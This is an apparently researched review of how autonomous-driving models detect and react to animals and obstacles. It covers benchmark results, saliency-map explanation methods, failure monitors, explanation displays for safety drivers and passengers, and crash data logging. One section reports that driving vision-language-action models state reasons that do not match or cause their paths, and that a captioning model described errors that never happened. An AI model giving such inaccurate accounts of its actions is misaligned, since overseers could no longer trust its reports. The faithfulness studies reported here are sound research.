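The model's internal information about the obstacle's position was accurate enough to help its plans avoid the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues left the model unchanged but pushed each plan away from the obstacle as the plan was being generated. When they used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. At a set of new sites, they estimated the position from the model's internal numbers, and the share fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. Exact positions would have reduced it to 6.0 per cent.

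More training on ordinary driving can make the problem worse. Theodoridis and colleagues compared successive versions of ReCogDrive at speeds below 20 km/h. As its score for normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, its ΔP for stationary cars fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. A change of action head between the first two versions may explain part of the fall.

### Learning to brake without seeing an animal

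Retraining the action head may be enough if the picture-understanding part already registers that something is in the way. Theodoridis and colleagues tried this with an earlier version of ReCogDrive. They first considered reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several plans and is trained towards the better ones. The model made 32 attempts in each of 300 scenes, but only 1.3 per cent of the scenes yielded a safe plan that training would have reinforced, so they wrote the correct plans themselves.

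Each of these plans follows the recorded path but brakes steadily to stop one metre before the object. If even braking at 8 metres per second squared would not achieve this, the plan brakes at that rate. They made 11,742 training examples this way, using pedestrians and cars but no animals. To stop the model from braking at any trace of editing, they added as many examples with the object about four metres to the side, where the correct plan was to drive on as recorded. An equal number of unedited scenes helped preserve the model's normal driving. The part of the model that interprets images stayed fixed during training, which took only 276 steps.

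On the test scenes with pedestrians and cars, ΔP averaged over all four look-ahead times rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The score for normal driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. In the original scenes, which had no added hazard, the model shortened its plan by a fifth or more in only 0.9 per cent of cases.

The researchers then placed animals (a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep) side-on in the car's path in 291 scenes. Before retraining, ΔP was 0.1 points, so the model effectively ignored them. After retraining, it was 28.1 points. With 291 scenes, chance could move that figure by about five points either way, far too little to explain the difference. When the car still hit something, it was travelling 8.7 km/h slower than if it had planned without the animal in the picture.

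ReCogDrive therefore applied some of the braking it had learned for people and cars to animals. It still did worse with animals than with the objects it was trained on, and roughly seven in ten plans were probably still unsafe, because almost none of the original plans would have missed the animal. Most of those collisions must have been avoidable, since full braking is too weak only at the higher speeds with the half-second look-ahead time.

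Retraining only the action head also supports the idea that the fixed part already registered a blocked path, but it does not show that this part recognised a camel. The action head may have learned to brake for any large shape on the road ahead, which would work just as well for braking. Inserting an object with no name, such as a random lump, would be a simple way to test this.

The model could also have learned to brake for traces of editing in its path, since the side-placed examples only taught it to ignore them elsewhere. The researchers checked this for vehicles in a second test, using 308 unedited pictures in which a real vehicle stood almost still 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed data, so that the self-driving car appeared to be approaching the vehicle. P, the share of safe plans, was 6.8 per cent before retraining and 54.2 per cent after. These figures can't be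 compared with the ΔP of 28.1 points for animals, because calculating ΔP requires a version of the scene without the vehicle, and none exists. There was no matching test with real animals.

The examples with objects to the side may also have taught the model something unhelpful, because they reward it for driving past a person or car four metres away without slowing. That is usually right for a parked car, but a moose trotting at three metres a second covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. The test did not include animals beside the road, so it is unknown whether the retrained model would slow down for one.

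### From test scenes to real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their scores carry over to real roads. CARLA reuses a small set of pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles, so a model trained there can succeed by memorising them. A company that trains its software on millions of real miles gives it far more variety, and its cars may not rely on human legs to recognise that something is crossing the road. The comparison between the two routes in each pair is more reliable than the scores themselves, because both routes have the same artificial graphics.

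Edited pictures of real roads are better evidence about models trained on real recordings. The inserted objects do not look entirely real, but models also failed in scenes with real stationary vehicles. In those scenes, none of the plans from ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM were safe at look-ahead times of one second or less, and at most 1 per cent were safe at 1.5 seconds.

ReactBench-AD scores only one plan per scene, whereas a real car makes a new plan several times a second and might brake a moment later. Cercola and colleagues tested whether replanning helps Alpamayo 1.5 brake in time. In 24 reconstructed scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, the model replanned repeatedly and slowed by about two metres a second, but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. Reacting late is therefore a real weakness of this model, at least with cars.

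These are research models, though, and nobody outside the companies can run the same tests on the software in a Waymo or a Tesla. A commercial car may also have a separate emergency braking system that overrides a bad plan. ReactBench-AD only uses speeds between 5 and 40 km/h, while the most dangerous encounters with moose happen on fast roads. All five animals stand still on the ground, so the test would not have exposed Volvo's problem with hopping kangaroos.

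## Can explanation methods show why a system missed or misread an object?

Suppose a car's camera records a black bear on all fours on grass beside a country road. The detector can label objects as "cow" or "bear", but its training pictures show thousands of cows and very few bears. It might label the bear "cow" or report nothing. Explanation methods can suggest causes for both failures, but they work better on the wrong label, because it comes with a score that an engineer can trace back to the picture.

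### How software computes a saliency map

The simplest kind of saliency map starts from the raw score for "cow". For each pixel, the software works out how much that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

saliency of a pixel = change in the "cow" score / change in the pixel's value.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates saliency with a model of two inputs, score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The saliency of the first input is its weight, w₁, which is the slope of the score as that input changes. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.1, changing the first input affects the score thirty times as much as changing the second by the same amount. In a real network, these slopes change sharply between almost identical pictures, so the raw map is speckled. SmoothGrad smooths the map by adding different random noise to several copies of the picture and averaging their maps.

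Other methods cover parts of the picture and record how far the score falls. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the bear gets a "cow" score of 80 per cent. Covering its head lowers the score to 78 per cent, covering its body to 35, and covering the grass to 45. The detector apparently relied on the body and the grass and hardly used the head, which is a useful clue because a bear and a cow differ most in the head. But the scores don't show whether the colour, bulk or outline of the body mattered. The training images may also not have included such patches, so part of the fall in the score may be a reaction to the patch itself.

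### Why a missed bear is harder to explain

If the detector reports nothing, there is no "cow" score to explain. The engineer has to choose a value inside the detector instead, and the right choice depends on the step at which the detector missed the bear.

A miss is easiest to explain when the detector drew a box around the object but discarded it because its score was too low. In an example from *DExT* (2022), a set of tools for explaining detectors, a motorcycle received a confidence of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The saliency map for the rejected box clearly highlighted the tank, the right throttle and other parts of the motorcycle. The detector had therefore picked up relevant features, but they weren't enough to raise the score to the threshold. A similar map for a missed bear would suggest that more training examples or a lower threshold could help.

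If the detector drew no box around the object, the engineer can supply one. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, a method that accepts any box and label, including ones the detector never produced. It covers random parts of the picture many times and records how closely the detector's outputs match the supplied box and label. In one example, the detector missed a backpack, but the resulting map highlighted its straps. A blank map suggests that the network never learned the features it needed. If the detector's list of labels did not include "bear", the engineer could not ask about bears, only about a listed label such as "cow".

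A detector can also miss an object at any of several stages. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five ways this happens and tied each to a component of the detector. They measured how often each occurred in two widely used detectors and found that the proportions differed significantly between standard image datasets and robotics applications. An engineer therefore can't assume that the usual cause of misses on a benchmark also explains a miss on a forest road.

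A miss also has to be noticed before it can be explained. In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) planned a program that would check a detector's decisions while the car drives and give reasons. He pointed out that a checker that runs only when the detector reports something can catch false detections but not misses. To catch misses too, he proposed building the check into the network.

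### Maps that ignore what the network learned

The main objection to saliency maps is that some would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by replacing the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, and comparing the new maps with the original. It does this either to one layer at a time or to more and more layers until the whole network is random. If the map of the bear still traces the bear's outline after this, it cannot help anyone debug the detector, because a program that finds edges would trace the same outline without any training on cows or bears.

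Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed such tests, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). A second test trains a network on shuffled labels, so that the label "cow" is unrelated to what the image shows, and checks whether the explanation maps change.

The objection applies to particular methods, and engineers can use the test to help choose between them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for every method it tried that left the gradients unmodified, the maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. For one of these methods, randomizing the last layer alone brought the maps' rank correlation with the originals close to zero. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own maps before relying on them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency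 Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the test to models that detect objects, rather than models that label whole pictures.

But the result of a sanity check can depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. A good map should mark that object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The design also gives the test a known right answer, which ordinary pictures lack. An engineer could similarly train a detector on cows that appear only on grass, then check whether a mapping method marks the grass. Passing the randomisation test alone is weaker evidence, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong thing.

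### Changing one thing at a time

A saliency map suggests which parts of an image affected the detector's output. An engineer can check this with a counterfactual test, which means changing only one thing in the image and running the detector again.

| Change to the picture | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Move the bear from grass to asphalt | the "cow" score collapses | the detector used pasture as a sign of cows |
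| Lighten the fur | the missed bear gets a box | too little contrast |
| Turn the bear to face the camera | "cow" changes to "bear" | too few bears seen from the side in training |

Recording the scores is better than only checking whether the label changes. Suppose the bear's "cow" score is 80 per cent with dark fur and a grass background, and 60 per cent if either the fur or the background changes. The label stays "cow" in both cases, so it doesn't show that either feature matters. If changing both lowers the score to 20 per cent, either feature was enough to support the label without the other.

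Editing an image can itself change the detector's output. The engineer should cut the bear out and paste it back where it was, to check that the detector isn't reacting to the cut. Traces left behind when an object is removed can also affect the result. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had to remove objects from driving scenes, so they asked five people to rate three editing tools. The best averaged 4.61 out of 5, probably because it also erased shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers discarded edits that left evidence of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. A shadow left on the road could likewise be evidence of the bear.

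### Which part of the picture lowers confidence

The detector may also label the bear "cow" with little confidence. An engineer then wants to know what in the picture is unfamiliar, which ordinary saliency maps don't address, since they explain the label. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, worked on this question with networks that label whole pictures. Their confidence score is

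chance that the label is right if the picture resembles the training data × chance that it does.

Five methods were tried for tracing a low score to regions of the picture. Three of them crop, mask or alter one region at a time and recompute the score. A fourth uses gradients of the confidence score. The fifth, reconstruction, hides a region and has another network fill it in, and a large error means the region is unfamiliar.

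In one test, the networks trained on pictures of an empty simulated moon and were then given pictures with astronauts and buildings. In another, they trained on German speed limit signs of 30 km/h and above and were then given 20 km/h signs. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar pixels each method found, and the percentage of the pixels it marked as unfamiliar that really were.

| Method | Moon: found | Moon: correct | Signs: found | Signs: correct |
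|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 70.0 | 26.5 | 54.4 | 2.3 |
| Masking | 33.1 | 65.1 | 20.3 | 4.6 |
| Altering | 29.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 12.8 |
| Gradients | 51.3 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 12.8 |
| Reconstruction | 88.9 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 26.2 |

Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, found only 32.5 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels on the moon, and 25.3 per cent of its marks were correct. Reconstruction did far better there, but on the signs nearly three-quarters of its marks were wrong. The paper reports 92 per cent overall accuracy for reconstruction on the signs, but its other figures imply that only about 3.5 per cent of the pixels were unfamiliar, so a method that marked nothing would have scored about 96 per cent.

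The signs were harder because a 2 looks much like a 3, and a bear that looks much like a cow could cause the same problem. Reconstruction also measures only how unfamiliar a region is, so it can flag a strange object that had no effect on the classifier's label. The gradient method is less accurate at finding strange objects, but it measures what the confidence score depends on.

Glare or noise can also lower confidence, and that drop can't be traced to a single region of the picture. So Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, took each low-confidence picture and generated a similar one that the network would be confident about. On the moon pictures, the best methods tended to remove the strange objects and correct the brightness of overexposed pictures. The researchers then gave a language model (Llama 3.2) the original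 picture, with or without the generated one, and asked it to explain the low confidence, which had one of six known causes in each picture.

With the original picture alone, the language model identified the true cause in 19 per cent of cases. That figure overstates its ability, because it was right about nearly all the pixelated pictures and hardly any others, as it would be if it answered "pixelation" most of the time. With both pictures, it was right in 35 to 37 per cent of cases on the moon images and 29 to 31 per cent on the signs. For unfamiliar objects, the category a bear belongs to, its accuracy rose from 8 per cent to between 21 and 28 per cent on the moon images but never exceeded 2 per cent on the signs.

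Further training on a few thousand examples raised the average to at least 95 per cent, even without the generated pictures. But those examples covered the same six causes as the test, so the result provides little evidence about causes outside those six.

### ThirdEye

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) used saliency maps, which engineers usually study after a failure, to predict failures. They worked with DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a camera picture into a steering angle, as it drove round a simulated track. The maps concentrated on the edges of the lane in normal driving, but tended to spread into the background shortly before the car left the road.

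ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces it to one number. The researchers compared three ways of doing this: taking the map's average brightness, taking its average change since the previous frame, and measuring how badly a second network, trained only on maps from normal driving, reproduces it. ThirdEye gives a warning when the number exceeds a threshold set so that 5 per cent of normal driving would trigger it.

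The 349 failures in the test came from 51 laps in darkness, rain, snow or fog, and 20 sunny laps with deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2. A warning counted if it came one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. The table compares the version based on change between frames with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that uses only the camera images. Recall is the percentage of failures predicted, and precision is the percentage of warnings that were right.

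| Conditions | ThirdEye, recall | ThirdEye, precision | SelfOracle, recall | SelfOracle, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100 | 30 | 87 | 23 |
| Milder weather | 96 | 34 | 98 | 23 |
| Damaged networks | 100 | 69 | 74 | 48 |
| Average | 99 | 44 | 86 | 31 |

ThirdEye's advantage was largest with the damaged networks, probably because the pictures on those laps looked normal and only the way the network processed them had changed. ThirdEye predicted 98 per cent of failures even three seconds before they happened.

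More than half the warnings were still false, even though the test had about five failures per lap. On a real road, where failures are rare, a 5 per cent false alarm rate on one-second windows would mean 180 false warnings an hour. The track also had no animals. If a network did not respond to a bear, its maps would stay on the lane edges and look normal, so ThirdEye would give no warning. When ThirdEye does give a warning, it doesn't identify what made the map unusual.

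### Generating failures and captions for them

An engineer can't tell from one picture of a missed bear whether the failure was a fluke. *AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the American research organisation MITRE, describes a way to produce more failures of the same kind. The researchers cut the object out of a photograph and used an image generator to create a new background around it. At each step, they steered the generator towards backgrounds that increased the detector's error. The object's pixels stayed the same, so any new failure had to come from the surroundings.

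The researchers used cars, trucks and a drone, and 6.58 per cent of the generated pictures made the detector miss the object, mislabel it or report something that wasn't there. Without a rate for backgrounds generated without the nudging, it is hard to say how much the nudging helped. The researchers then edited some of the pictures that had caused failures. Changing the season to winter did not restore detection, and neither did painting the car red or blue, so the car's original colour was probably not the cause in those pictures.

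In the last step, GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, received each image with a Grad-CAM map laid over it and wrote a short caption about what might have misled the detector. The captions described the picture and map accurately for 99 per cent of 123 car images, but were much worse at identifying which errors had occurred. When the detector had made no mistake, the captions correctly mentioned no error only 17 per cent of the time for cars and 23 per cent for trucks.

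The instructions probably encouraged this. The researchers asked the language model what might have misled the detector into misclassifying, missing or inventing an object, though it could skip a question if it found no evidence. They also withheld the detector's results so that the captions would not simply fit the outcome. Given a map and a leading question, a language model can write a plausible account of a failure that never happened. The captions identified 92 per cent of the errors where a car was mislabelled, but only 65 per cent of those where a car was missed.

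The team inspected the pictures and found that missed cars tended to coincide with low contrast from fog or rain. In 67 per cent of those pictures, the map marked the road. But the published breakdown covers only failures. If the map also marks the road when the detector finds the car, attention to the road doesn't explain the misses.

### When a driving model states its reasons

Some vision-language-action models write a reason before they plan a path, such as "slow down for the bear on the right". These reasons are easy to understand, but they need testing like any other explanation, because in ReactBench-AD the Alpamayo models often braked less than their written reasons required.

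Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Models could still plan well without it, so Song and colleagues suggested that the text was a by-product. Manalu and colleagues tested finished models more directly. They edited a model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan again from the same pictures. A harmless paraphrase can also shift the path a little, so they subtracted that shift and compared the remainder with the change caused by blanking out the cameras.

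The table gives their results as percentages of the camera effect. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side the text stated. ORION's results come from nuScenes scenes, and the others come from NVIDIA recordings.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the decision in it | Path matches stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
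| ORION | 7% | −1% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did. Perhaps the text and the path both follow from the navigation instruction. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the content of its text, but the direction it stated predicted its path no better than chance. Checking whether a stated reason matches the car's path therefore doesn't show whether the reason influenced that path.

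The test counts ignoring a false sentence as weak dependence on the text, but ignoring it may be sensible when the model's cameras show the truth. The direction test also uses only the path's endpoint, so it can misjudge small nudges, which Alpamayo's statements often concern. For example, a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model's text had cited as the reason. None of the new texts still cited the removed object. This is encouraging, because a text that still cited a bear after the bear had been removed would be worthless as an explanation. But the new path did not always match the new text.

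In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train a planner whose reasoning better matches the scene and its own driving. They first compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that the later one often planned better paths even where its reasoning was no better. They then built a critic, Pinocchio, which checks whether the scene description fits the picture, the justification fits the description, and the manoeuvre and path fit the justification. A planner trained with Pinocchio's scores was consistent at every step in 61.4 per cent of German test scenes, compared with 43.4 per cent for one trained only to match human paths. The Pinocchio-trained planner's average path error was about 4 per cent higher.

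Foutter and colleagues also used Google's Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new planner chose a path that responded properly to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of the scenes, compared with 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. It also gave the right reason in its text in only 7.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of about two scenes. Gemini also labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so any blind spot it has could affect all three steps. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even when the text is fully consistent with the path, the model could have computed the path some other way.

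### From diagnosis to repair

An explanation of a failure is a guess about its cause, which an engineer can test by acting on it. For example, Foutter and colleagues found that a planner's reasons were only loosely linked to its paths, so they changed the training and tested the new planner on new hazards.

For the bear labelled "cow", the saliency map marked the grass. If the grass caused the error, the "cow" score should fall when the engineer edits the image to put the bear on asphalt, and the score for a real cow should fall there too. If both scores fall, the engineer retrains the detector on images of bears and cows on roads, in forests and on grass, then tests it on new recordings of bears.

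An improvement on that test would not prove that the grass caused the errors, because the new pictures also show the detector more bears. The engineer also needs to train a second detector with the same number of extra bears and cows, all on grass. For example, the original detector might mislabel half the bears in the new recordings. If the pictures with varied backgrounds reduce this to 10 per cent and the grass pictures reduce it only to 40 per cent, the background was a large part of the problem. If both reduce it to 15 per cent, the main problem was too few bears in the training pictures, and the map was misleading.

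The fix for the missed bear may be different. If lightening its fur in the image makes the detector draw a box, more daytime pictures of bears are unlikely to help much. Better headlights or a lidar might, and the new test would have to be done at night with something as dark as a bear. If the detector had drawn a box but rejected it because its confidence was only 22 per cent, a lower threshold might be enough, but the test must then also count how often the car brakes for shadows.

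The final test should exclude the recording that prompted the diagnosis, because a detector that now labels the bear in that recording correctly may still label another bear as a cow. Uber's replay of its fatal crash had the weakness of testing on the same case that prompted the diagnosis.

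## Do explanations help passengers, safety drivers and crash investigators?

An engineer can spend days working out why a detector missed a bear, but a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a test car and takes over when it makes a mistake, may have only a few seconds. A passenger in a driverless car may have time to listen to an explanation but has no controls. A crash investigator has months but only the data that the car stored.

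### What a safety driver learned from CW-Net

The most direct evidence about safety drivers comes from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which explains a car's driving through concepts such as "close to cyclist". CW-Net is built into the planner, which in this car is a neural network.

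1. The first part of the planner condenses the car's surroundings into a list of numbers that people cannot read.
2. CW-Net converts those numbers into a probability for each concept on its list. It learned to do this from 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts, according to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.
3. The last part of the planner uses the concepts to score the possible paths, and the car follows the best one.
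4. A screen shows the person in the car how strongly each concept is active.

The third step makes the explanation faithful, because the planner chooses a path using the same concepts that appear on the screen. Kenny and colleagues also describe a variant that works out the concepts after the decision, which may be less faithful. Having to work through concepts doesn't seem to make the planner drive much worse. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference from leading planners at under 1 per cent, though he works for Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors.

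The team installed CW-Net in a Motional car and tested it on a private track with a safety driver. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there, and the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The explanation was therefore wrong about the road but accurately reflected why the planner stopped the car, which made it useful to the people trying to fix the planner.

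In another case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value shown on the screen for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup braking system had stopped the car. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the car's detector had found the cyclist, but the researchers had not set up this experimental planner to receive information about cyclists.

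The screen gave the driver a reason to be suspicious, but it could not show that the backup system had stopped the car, because CW-Net explains only the planner. In a fourth case, which Kenny and colleagues dropped, the explanation influenced people, but the reason it gave later turned out not to be the cause of what the car did.

A few cases on a track cannot show how often such explanations help, so the team also ran studies online. The 2024 version of the paper reports one with 120 participants. The version that *Nature* published in September 2026 uses different samples, according to The Rundown. One study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed data from 99 people and compared the concepts with a display of speed and steering. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

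Those participants watched recordings and did not have to brake. A person was also driving the car in the public-road recordings, so the evidence from a car driving itself comes from the track. The project's own website says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, as The Rundown reports. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

### A moose on CW-Net's screen

CW-Net's concept lists include no animals, so we can only infer what it would display for a moose. If the planner treated the moose as an obstacle, the most likely concept would be "approaching stopped vehicle". A safety driver would then see the car brake correctly while the screen showed a false reason. The mismatch would be worth reporting to the engineers, because a planner that treats moose as parked vehicles might fail when a moose starts walking.

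A short list of concepts could also affect the driving. Tomov writes that the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. If so, anything about a moose that matches no concept cannot influence the choice of path, even if the earlier part detected it clearly. A fixed-list detector has the same weakness. Adding a concept such as "close to large animal" would help only if the training scenes contained enough large animals.

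Suppose instead that the test car uses a different system, which stops for the moose but announces "cow". The safety driver should not take over, since stopping was right, but should record the wrong label because it matters for the next test. "Unknown object ahead" is a better message for someone who can look up and identify the object. It is even more useful before the car has decided what to do, because it warns the driver not to rely on the car's forecast.

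### Two seconds before impact

Whether a driver can act on such a message depends on takeover time, the interval between a request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. An earlier analysis of 520 cases gave an average of 2.72 seconds, which is mostly useful as a rough guide to ordinary drivers. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars.

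At 90 km/h, a moose two seconds ahead is 50 metres away. A driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds uses up 28.5 of those metres before braking. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples, the car hits the moose at

√(25² − 2 × 7 × 21.5) = 18 metres a second, or 65 km/h.

A driver who needs 2.72 seconds hits it at full speed. The table compares both drivers with a car that brakes by itself after half a second.

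| Warning before impact at 90 km/h | Car brakes by itself | Driver, 1.14 s | Driver, 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (50 m) | 36 km/h | 65 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 3 s (75 m) | stops in time | stops in time | 83 km/h |
| 4 s (100 m) | stops in time | stops in time | 48 km/h |
| 5 s (125 m) | stops in time | stops in time | stops in time |

These figures are optimistic, because they assume the driver brakes fully from the first touch of the pedal and allow no time for an explanation. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "unknown object ahead" takes more than a second to say. "Stopping because a large animal is in my lane" takes more than three, so the car would reach the moose before the sentence ended. A sharp tone could warn the driver to look up sooner, but it would not explain why.

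Liang and colleagues point out that a minority of drivers take much longer than average to take over, and they recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. In the studies they compared, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended buffer was another 6 seconds. At 90 km/h, a car travels 216 metres in those 8.65 seconds. A car could seldom predict that far ahead that a moose was going to step onto the road. If it asked for help whenever a moose might step out, drivers could come to treat very early requests as false alarms.

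Some cars give the driver far less time than this. In track tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifting out of their lane prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they crossed the line. The tests did not involve animals, but they show that a prompt can come too late even when a problem develops gradually.

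A car that can warn of an animal two seconds before impact has already detected it, so it should brake immediately and explain later. An explanation is therefore most useful to a person behind the wheel well before an encounter. A message such as "animal detection is poor on this road after dark", shown a minute before the car reaches a forest, would give the driver time to put down a phone and watch the roadside. The CW-Net screen similarly helped the safety driver learn from one stop to be careful at the next.

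### What passengers felt in the Oxford study

A passenger in a driverless car does not have to take over, so the main question is how explanations affect the journey. In *A transparency paradox?* (2025), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford tested whether passengers are better off with detailed explanations that reveal the car's mistakes or vague ones that hide them. Their 39 participants wore a virtual-reality headset in a driving simulator. Each took three automated drives of about four minutes, in varying order, and heard a recorded voice explain what the car was doing.

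On one drive the explanations were vague. The voice called every pedestrian a "road user", every cyclist or car a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", so the explanations could not reveal a confusion between a car and a van. On another drive they were specific, and one of the 22 was wrong, for example calling a car a "van". On the remaining drive 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist or described a green light as switched off. The researchers had put errors only into the explanations, and the car drove correctly every time.

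After each drive, the passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the drive whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average per drive | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

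Frequent errors made people more anxious than either of the other drives did, and made them feel less safe than a single error did. But vague explanations, which hid the errors, had no measurable benefit over specific explanations that revealed a single error. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when detection is nearly perfect, but their data don't fully support this. The difference in perceived safety between the vague drive and the drive with one error was 0.04 points and could easily be chance. The vague drive also lasted over a minute longer, and people pressed the button almost equally often per minute on both.

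The comments fit the idea that people judged an explanation by whether it matched what they could see. About a quarter of the participants called the nearly correct explanations plausible, and 64 per cent called the half-wrong ones implausible. Six found the vague ones unintelligible, but one felt that the car understood its surroundings better when it used general words, because those words were correct. An earlier related paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), had similarly suggested that the level of detail might not matter much for perceived safety or anxiety, but might affect whether passengers think about taking over.

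### "Cow" or "unknown object ahead"?

The Oxford drives were about traffic, not wildlife, so applying their results to a moose is an inference. A passenger whose car stops for a moose but announces "cow" is in much the same position as one who heard "cyclist" for a pedestrian, because in both cases the car acted correctly but gave the wrong name. One such error on an otherwise accurate journey would probably do little harm to the passenger's confidence, though it might do more than the error in the study, because a moose looks less like a cow than a car looks like a van.

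The message "Unknown object ahead" is vague, but unlike the vague messages in the study, it indicates that the car hasn't identified the object. This could worry a passenger who can see that the object is a moose, or reassure someone who has wondered what the car does when it is unsure. The study didn't test messages of this kind, so its results don't show which reaction is more likely.

"Stopping for a large animal" is probably the best message when the software can recognize one. It is accurate for a moose, a cow or a horse, and it explains the stop. It also gives passengers a reason to stay inside, which is the one safety decision left to them. Someone who hears "unknown object" might open the door to look, and a moose or a bear is dangerous to a person on foot.

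A company should still keep the detector's original label in its records. If the voice says "large animal" but the stored label is "vehicle", an engineer needs the stored label. The Oxford results show that vague wording concealed the errors without making passengers feel less safe, so passengers' comfort is poor evidence of how well a car detects things.

### What an investigator needs from the car

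If a self-driving car hits a moose without braking, the investigator has to find which stage of the driving system failed. That requires data from every stage, timestamped by the same clock.

| What the investigator wants to know | What the car must have stored |
|---|---|
| When did the moose come into view? | camera pictures, lidar points and radar echoes |
| Did the detector find it? | all boxes and scores, including those below the threshold |
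| Did the software keep track of it? | tracks, with every change of label |
| Did the software expect it to move? | forecasts |
| Why did the car not brake? | possible paths, their scores and the path chosen |
| Which system controlled the brakes? | commands from the planner, the backup system and any driver |
| Can someone repeat the failure? | exact software version and sensor settings |

The discarded boxes matter most for an unfamiliar animal, because a log of accepted detections doesn't show whether a moose scored just below the threshold or never got a box. An investigator can sometimes recover the missing scores by running the same software on the stored sensor data. But tiny differences between computers can push a borderline score across the threshold, so it is safer to save the scores during the drive.

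The amount of data from a single crash is manageable. The nuScenes car described at the start, with six cameras and one lidar, produces roughly 340 megabytes of uncompressed data a second. Thirty seconds take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, but ten hours of driving take up about 12 terabytes. Cars therefore tend to save full recordings only when something triggers it, and if a car never detected an animal, there may be nothing to trigger a recording.

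### What the law requires

American federal rules do not demand a recording of what the software detected. They set standards for event data recorders, the crash recorders in ordinary cars, which store figures such as speed and braking. A recorder has to save an event if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. For an animal that stays against the front of the car, the change is roughly

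car's speed × animal's mass / (animal's mass + car's mass).

A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram deer at 77 km/h, the speed of the Waymo in Burlingame, slows by about 2.6 km/h. The recorder doesn't trigger at so small a change in speed unless an airbag goes off. Hitting a 450-kilogram moose at 90 km/h could slow the car by 16 km/h, or by less if the moose slides over the bonnet.

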